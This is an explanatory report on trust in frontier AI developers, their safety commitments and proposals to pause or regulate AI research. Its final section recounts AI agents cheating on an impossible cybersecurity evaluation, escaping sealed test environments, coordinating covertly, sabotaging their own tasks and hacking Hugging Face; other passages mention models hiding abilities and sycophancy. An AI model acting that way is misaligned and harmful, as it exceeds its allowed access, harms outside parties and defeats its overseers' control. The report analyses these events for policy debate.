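# Whether AI developers can be trusted, and whether a pause or international regulation of AI research is safest

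## What is the dispute about, and what would it mean to trust a developer?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The heads of three of them have signed a statement that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These companies still mostly decide how fast to build the technology and what precautions to take. Some people accept that, because they think the companies are careful or because they fear that someone worse would take their place. Others want governments to set the rules, or to agree to stop the most advanced work until scientists know how to do it safely. The dispute is partly about the technology and partly about whether these companies deserve to be believed.

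### The technology and its makers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. These systems write software, answer questions in medicine or law and, when run as "agents", carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A developer is a company that trains them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview from September 2026, the national security specialist Connor Martin puts four American companies at the top. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, chaired by its co-founder Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini, and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, makes Grok. Meta also trains frontier models, as do DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies. DeepSeek releases open-weight models,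 which anyone can download and run and which the developer cannot take back.

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A developer trains the model by running text and other data through it and adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. Nobody programs the resulting behaviour line by line, so it can surprise the people who built the model.

Training an AI system takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy, summarising the International AI Safety Report of 2026, reports that the largest runs in 2025 likely used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If every person alive did one sum a second, they would need about 400 million years to do as many. Regulators care about compute because chips are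 easier to count than ideas. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) treats total training compute as a good proxy for how powerful a system is. Many proposals rely on a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run needs monitoring or a licence, or becomes illegal. The proxy becomes less accurate over time, because better methods can produce a more powerful system with the same number of operations.

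Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and can do harm without being malicious. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

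Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, though several developers have said they mean to build one. The word is sometimes used more loosely, so it may mean quite different things in a presidential speech and a scientists' petition. A bill in the US Congress also applies it to any AI capable of destroying humanity, and President Donald Trump has said he will call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported.

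One possible route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. The idea stayed speculative for half a century. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, but added that AI systems were not yet building successors on their own. Critics doubted that this threshold was near. By September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the process was starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people could lose control, because every method for securing and monitoring AI would have to work on systems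 that no person had designed.

### The options, and the trouble with the word "pause"

Proposals for governing this work run from leaving developers alone to taking the decision out of their hands.

| Option | What happens to frontier training | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | It continues at whatever speed each developer chooses | The developer |
| National regulation | It continues under legal conditions, such as testing, inspection or licences | One government |
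| Pacing | It continues, but capabilities grow more slowly | Developers jointly, or governments |
| Pause | It stops for a time and then resumes | Developers or governments |
| Halt | It stops with no fixed end, until stated conditions hold | Governments, in most versions by treaty |
| International control | It continues, if at all, under the supervision of an international body or inside one | That body |

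The steps can overlap. A national law might impose pacing, and an international body might enforce a halt. International control comes last because it would give developers the least say, although an international body that ran its own research could in principle move quickly.

Journalists, and often campaigners, use "pause" for half of the entries in this table. Fortune described Anthropic's June post as urging "an industrywide pause". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* described the same post as asking developers to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their successors, which would not commit anyone to stopping anything today. Altman used the word in another sense when he said that the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He was describing one company interrupting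 its work after an accident. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who wrote the bill in Congress, speak of pausing advanced AI until a new federal department exists and has issued safety rules. Their pause is a halt, because it has a condition for ending but no end date. The same bill would also ban superintelligence outright.

Confusing pacing with a pause matters most for Amodei, because a headline saying he demands a pause states the opposite of his position. He favours pacing, which he says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

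### Four tests of trust

In January 2026 Amodei listed AI companies themselves among the dangers of AI, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one. His reasons, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), were that the companies control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Whether to trust such a company depends on four questions, and it can do well on one and badly on another.

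A developer acts in good faith if it keeps its word. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Such a policy is useful if the company still follows it when doing so hurts its business. Sincerity alone is weak evidence that it will. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the commentator Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but expects Amodei's proposals to change whenever they get in Anthropic's way.

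Competence is a developer's ability to control what it builds. An honest company can lack it, and its honesty will not help much if it does. For example, engineers may intend to keep a system inside a test environment and find out only after it gets out that they did not know how.

Another question is whether developers benefit from restraint. Martin compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing each other, yet each may still do better by racing, whatever the other does. A company that races takes the market if its rival slows down, and avoids falling behind if its rival races too. So both race, and both end up with the outcome they like less. Martin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were each preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman had just postponed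 OpenAI's sale on safety grounds. The dilemma holds only if racing benefits the winner. The Future of Life Institute denies that it does, arguing that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. Much of the argument over a halt depends on which description is right, and on whether the people making the decisions believe it.

Checkability is whether an outsider could tell how a developer does on the other three. At present outsiders mostly read what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out that line as the essay's most telling. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside the company with access like an employee's.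 Karpf doubts that inspectors will stay independent if the industry pays them and no government backs them. Between states the same problem is called verification, meaning how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A law with penalties can deal with a company that breaks its promises. If a company is willing to slow down but commercial pressure prevents it from doing so alone, the rules have to bind its competitors too, perhaps including those abroad. Inspectors can deal with secrecy. Regulation of this sort risks regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules to their own advantage. But if no developer knows how to control the systems it is about to build, inspection and binding rules are not enough unless they can also stop the work. The case for a halt is strongest in this situation, because even an honest, well-inspected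 company under no commercial pressure would be building something it could not control.

### Three public statements, 2023 to 2025

The public argument took its present form with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories asked all developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key company, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors. Other AI research could continue. The letter also addressed trust, stating that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

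The first 1,100 or so names included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. Some signatures were false, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who replied that he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. The Institute blamed malicious entries made after the letter leaked early. The list eventually reached 31,810 names.

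Developers went on to train larger models instead of pausing, and Musk launched xAI that July. The letter did draw attention. Within days, UNESCO called on governments to adopt its framework for AI ethics, and an advocacy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to block new GPT releases.

Later in 2023 the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought it dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the debate, reports that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a six-month pause. Developers probably needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway. When the pause ended, the world would have been back where it started, or worse off. Chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so developers could have made a sudden jump, a problem known as overhang. Companies that ignored the pause would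 also have gained on those that observed it.

The debaters preferred other designs. In a "surgical" pause, the leading developers would stop just before AI became dangerous and use their lead to work on safety. If China were two years behind, they could stop for slightly less than two years. A "regulatory" pause would last until a working regulator existed. Others wanted a total stop or no pause at all. David Manheim, who took part, was surprised by how misleading the terms had been, since opponents often attacked something that supporters had not proposed. He also concluded that the two sides disagreed mostly about predictions rather than values. In his account, people who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and those who did not were mostly open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

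Amodei has since given a different reason for rejecting the 2023 letter. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and that studying them for that purpose was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has answered the case for pausing to do research, but not the case for pausing to build regulators and auditors, which was the letter's other purpose. An early start on that work would have been useful, and the Institute itself admitted that the work would take longer than six months.

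A much shorter statement, only one sentence long, appeared on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same scale. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories, along with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton (another Turing Award winner) and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement proposes no policy and binds nobody, which probably made it easier for the heads of three competing companies to endorse. It remains the clearest evidence that the people running these companies accept, at least in public, that the danger is real.

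The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, goes furthest. Launched on 22 October 2025, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public is strongly in favour. It does not specify who would decide whether these conditions are met. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories who seldom share a platform. They include Hinton, Bengio, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter put the number of signatures above 50,000 soon after the launch, and the Institute has since listed 134,015.

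The Institute published an American poll alongside it, in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, since a person can dislike the lack of regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing superintelligence. The relevant figure is the 64%, which is a clear majority, though the campaign itself released the poll.

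Reporters and signatories disagreed on what to call the demand. Bloomberg Government used "ban" in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The demand is for a halt, meaning a stop that ends when stated conditions hold, and it covers only superintelligence. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the text does not explain how a moratorium would work. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that a show of consensus gets people to work out such details.

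In 2026 the argument moved into AI companies and government. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. On 12 September, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sanders and Casar announced their bill eleven days later. That week Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. By November the White House had an accord on AI that encouraged outside evaluation, and Amodei was proposing principles for a federal law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

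## Have AI developers kept their safety promises?

Most of what developers promised in 2023 concerned systems that did not exist yet, so the promises required little of them at the time. By 2026 some of those systems were close, and the companies had to keep their promises or change them. Anthropic's case is the best documented, because the company made an unusually specific promise and later explained at length why it withdrew it.

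### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, before any other developer had a safety framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models available at the time. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. The policy required Anthropic to have certain security measures in place before training a model of a given level, and further safeguards before releasing it.

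Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release, or both if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them. It planned to test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that a training run could not pass from safe to dangerous between two tests. If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, training would stop. If the model had already become dangerous, Anthropic would lock away its parameters and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

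Anthropic said it could imagine loosening the rules in response to rivals only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening them. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but added that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

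Anthropic advertised this promise. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document it wrote for the British government, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and says Anthropic adopted the policy unilaterally.

Anthropic began loosening its commitments well before 2026. In October 2024 it widened the emergency clause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it could now lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. On 14 May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Later that month it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger level 3, and a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum published *Anthropic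 is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic explained the two 2025 changes in its changelog, and the reasons have some merit. Few employees could steal a model, for example, and the misuse it feared most was more likely to come from users who tricked the model into helping. Still, Anthropic weakened both obligations within weeks of launching the first model they would have applied to.

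### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole scaling policy. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opened with a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) omits that sentence and separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

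| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Publish an assessment of the risk and explain why going ahead is justified; delay only in two scenarios |
| If rivals are careless | No excuse, outside an extreme emergency | A recognised reason to proceed |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Defined before training reaches the level below | Recommendations for the industry, plus a public "roadmap" of non-binding goals |
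| Regular reporting | Test results after release, where possible | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |

The new policy commits Anthropic to delaying a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year, in two scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every relevant competitor can already make a strong case that its own models are safe, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. The policy therefore never requires a delay when several companies have similar capabilities and some of them are careless, which is roughly how Anthropic itself describes the industry. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever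 it sees fit, but any company has that freedom without a policy.

Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, say that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not keep up, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. For example, protection against theft by foreign states moved from the company's own obligations to the industry list, though existing safeguards stayed in place.

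Anthropic's old policy required it to publish a detailed safety argument once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only the higher one, the doubling of the pace of progress. The rewrite had been under discussion for about a year, and Anthropic had already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models without waiting for the threshold, so it would be unfair to call the change a last-minute dodge. Still, the public lost the commitment to a safety argument at the lower threshold just as models were getting close to it.

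### May a promise made in ignorance be revised?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the rewrite of Anthropic's as an employee, gives the fullest defence of the changes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that AI changes too quickly for rigid commitments, which can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety. He thinks people should judge each revision on its merits rather than treat every retreat as dishonourable. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe its commitments were more binding than they were.

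That argument is right in general, since a company that discovers its safety test does not work should change the test. But it only excuses Anthropic for things the company did not know in 2023, and Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite differ a good deal in how much they depend on what it learned later.

The company did learn that danger has no sharp edge. Anthropic (2026) recounts that its models came to pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Yet passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter either, partly because more powerful models arrived before it finished. A policy built on clear lines works badly under these conditions. (Version 1.0 had a procedure for an unclear alarm, which was to stop training while investigating, but its authors probably did not expect the uncertainty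 to last for years.)

Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and it considered them when it wrote the footnote. It now argues, perhaps correctly, that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the same point to TIME in remarks that Futurism quoted, saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic also cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible", as evidence that the strongest safeguards might be out of reach. Version 1.0 had already warned that compliance might need technical breakthroughs, and promised a pause in that case.

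Karnofsky's best argument is that if a company must stop when it finds a model dangerous, its staff have a powerful reason not to find it dangerous. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. This is a serious flaw in any self-enforced promise and a reason to have someone outside the company judge the danger, but version 3.0 mostly left that judgment to Anthropic. Its chief executive and another company officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. If rivals' behaviour plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to oversee it, must also approve. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. An April revision helped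 somewhat by letting the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By July Anthropic was on version 3.4, its fifth text in under five months, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Anthropic may also have benefited from its pause commitment while it lasted. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He does not say how many came for the pause commitment. But a company that gains staff and goodwill from its promises owes more to the people who relied on them than a company that was only discussing tentative plans. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite of the policy as an abandonment of many commitments and asks how far Anthropic had benefited from them. Nolan (2026), in *Inside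 Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that by November 2026 the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but then warmed to it. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that nobody will follow. That preference is reasonable, but it concedes that the promise to pause was not credible. Anthropic did not breach the letter of its policy, which always allowed amendments, and Karnofsky maintains that it has not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system. But it withdrew the promise before the promise could constrain it. Karnofsky also writes that he does not believe such a policy will make any frontier company pause alone for long. Outsiders should therefore read a safety framework as a description of what a company currently intends. The same applies to Amodei's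 assurance in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, since he specified no test for deciding this.

### OpenAI's framework and its missing computers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, graded models from low to critical in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was below critical. A revision in April 2025 reduced the grades to two. A model with "high" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI is supposed to halt development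 until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough at that level.

As written, this is now a firmer promise to stop than Anthropic's. But the same revision allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high or critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly admit the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are decent, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The critical level became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies. Whether the agents had reached that level depends on what the models could do.

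OpenAI's other large promise was easier to measure. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups. Altman replied to Leike that the company had more to do and was committed to doing it.

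Of the cases here, this looks most like a plainly broken promise, because OpenAI never openly revised it or argued that it had been a mistake. OpenAI published no figures that would have let anyone check whether it was keeping the promise, and the team it made the promise to is gone. Under the original wording, OpenAI could say that it still has time, because four years from the announcement ends only in July 2027, and a fifth of the chips it had in mid-2023 is a small share of what it has bought since.

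### Gagged staff and late reports

Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company keeps its word. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred staff from revealing that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

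Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. In July 2024, a co-founder acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a rule to version 2.0 of its policy that no such clause may stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Version 1.0 had no such rule and version 3.0 keeps it, so the policy has become stricter on this point.

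At the White House in 2023, and again at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to report publicly on its significant models. But it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental, which was a weak justification because the public could already use the model. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitment. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that year without a safety report, on the ground that it was not a frontier model, and xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish its report until August.

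The purpose of publishing a report is to let outsiders object before millions of people depend on a model, and a report that arrives even three weeks late is too late for that.

### Promises that changed what companies did

Some promises did work. Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. According to Karnofsky, the company would not have made its models so resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons without something very like the policy. The work needed engineers, sales staff and outside partners who all had other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to cooperate.

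Companies have also held back products. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, and in July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model for further safety tests. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its protections (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

Companies also publish unflattering information about themselves. After its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, skipped basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities in some tests, and failed to build in the promised sixfold margin in one area. It considered the risk minimal. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, which made the deadline easier to meet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists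 among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and may recognise more often that they are being tested. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that it had released a fawning version of ChatGPT although some of its testers had felt that something was off.

Progress on the new roadmap also looks good so far, if Anthropic's own assessment is right. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic both set this goal and assessed whether it had been met.

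The companies deserve credit in these cases, but most of the sacrifices were manageable. Anthropic reports that it put the level 3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy when it expected the safeguards for the next levels to be ruinously expensive. A delay of weeks or months is a real sacrifice in this industry, but it is much smaller than the open-ended stop that version 1.0 of the policy had promised.

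### What the scorecards measure

Individual cases can mislead, since critics remember the failures and companies the successes. Several groups have therefore scored developers systematically.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders had no evidence the company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company's security was poor, because firms have good reasons not to describe their defences.

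The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further than those made at the White House. Signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By Williams and Freund's count, 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed now have frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those twelve between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from older dangerous industries. The scores rate the quality of the documents and do not show whether companies followed them. Anthropic signed at Seoul, and version 3.0 of its framework is hard to reconcile with the commitment not to develop a model, which has no exception for careless rivals. But signatories choose their own thresholds, so a company can always stay below a threshold by raising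 it.

The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition came out in July. For the index, AI experts grade nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. An A is worth about four points and an F is worth zero.

| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
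| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had slipped in the index since the previous winter, and only Meta had improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the largest developers had weakened key commitments before governments had put anything lasting in their place.

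The Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it may grade harshly, especially on existential safety, where six of the nine companies failed. Such a bias would affect the level of the grades more than the ranking. A bigger problem is that graders depend heavily on what companies disclose, and cannot see internal memos or refused requests for computing power. OpenAI scored highest in the White House comparison despite the superalignment affair because the list of commitments being graded did not include its 20% pledge. The scores do show that developers differ too much for one judgment about trust to cover them all.

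### Asking for rules and paying to stop them

Developers have also made looser promises to support regulation. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. A month later TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to reduce the AI Act's burden on general-purpose systems. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

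California's SB 1047 was the clearest test of whether AI developers would accept legally binding safety rules. The 2024 bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and would have made them liable for catastrophic harm. Much of this resembled what the companies had already said they would do. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including the removal of the state's power to enforce the rules before any harm had occurred. After the legislature adopted many of its requests, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later, Anthropic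 endorsed SB 53, a milder California bill focused on transparency, and Newsom signed it.

It is reasonable for developers to prefer federal law, since 50 different state regimes could be a nuisance, but their preference would be more convincing if they had pushed hard for a strong federal law. Instead, OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to shield developers from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. That August, its president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million. The group later opposed Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation does not prove company policy. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own campaign groups.

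Anthropic spent money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay because it cost money, but a company that already met the proposed standards might also donate to make its competitors bear the same expense. The donation alone doesn't show which motive Anthropic had. Williams and Freund complain instead that Anthropic hasn't pressed hard enough for binding rules, given that it dropped its pause commitment on the grounds that only collective action could work.

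## Can developers control the systems they build?

A company can intend to keep all its promises and still lose control of its models. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later published a technical report on the break-in. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it.

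### What the agents did

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do. It relied on sealed test environments to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for days. About 95% of those in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

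Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI counted 198 of the 898 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them worked out how to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other work and followed coordinators. Some agents near the end of their allotted time agreed to wreck their own tasks in experiments that might help the others.

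On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. By the next day agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. About 700 eventually joined the attack, though at least one refused. METR found that the agents that joined recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part because they expected it to help their "peers".

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several server clusters. They also copied four private code repositories. OpenAI has correctly stressed that the incident did not affect its own customers' data. But the agents opened five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. *5 Things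 To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

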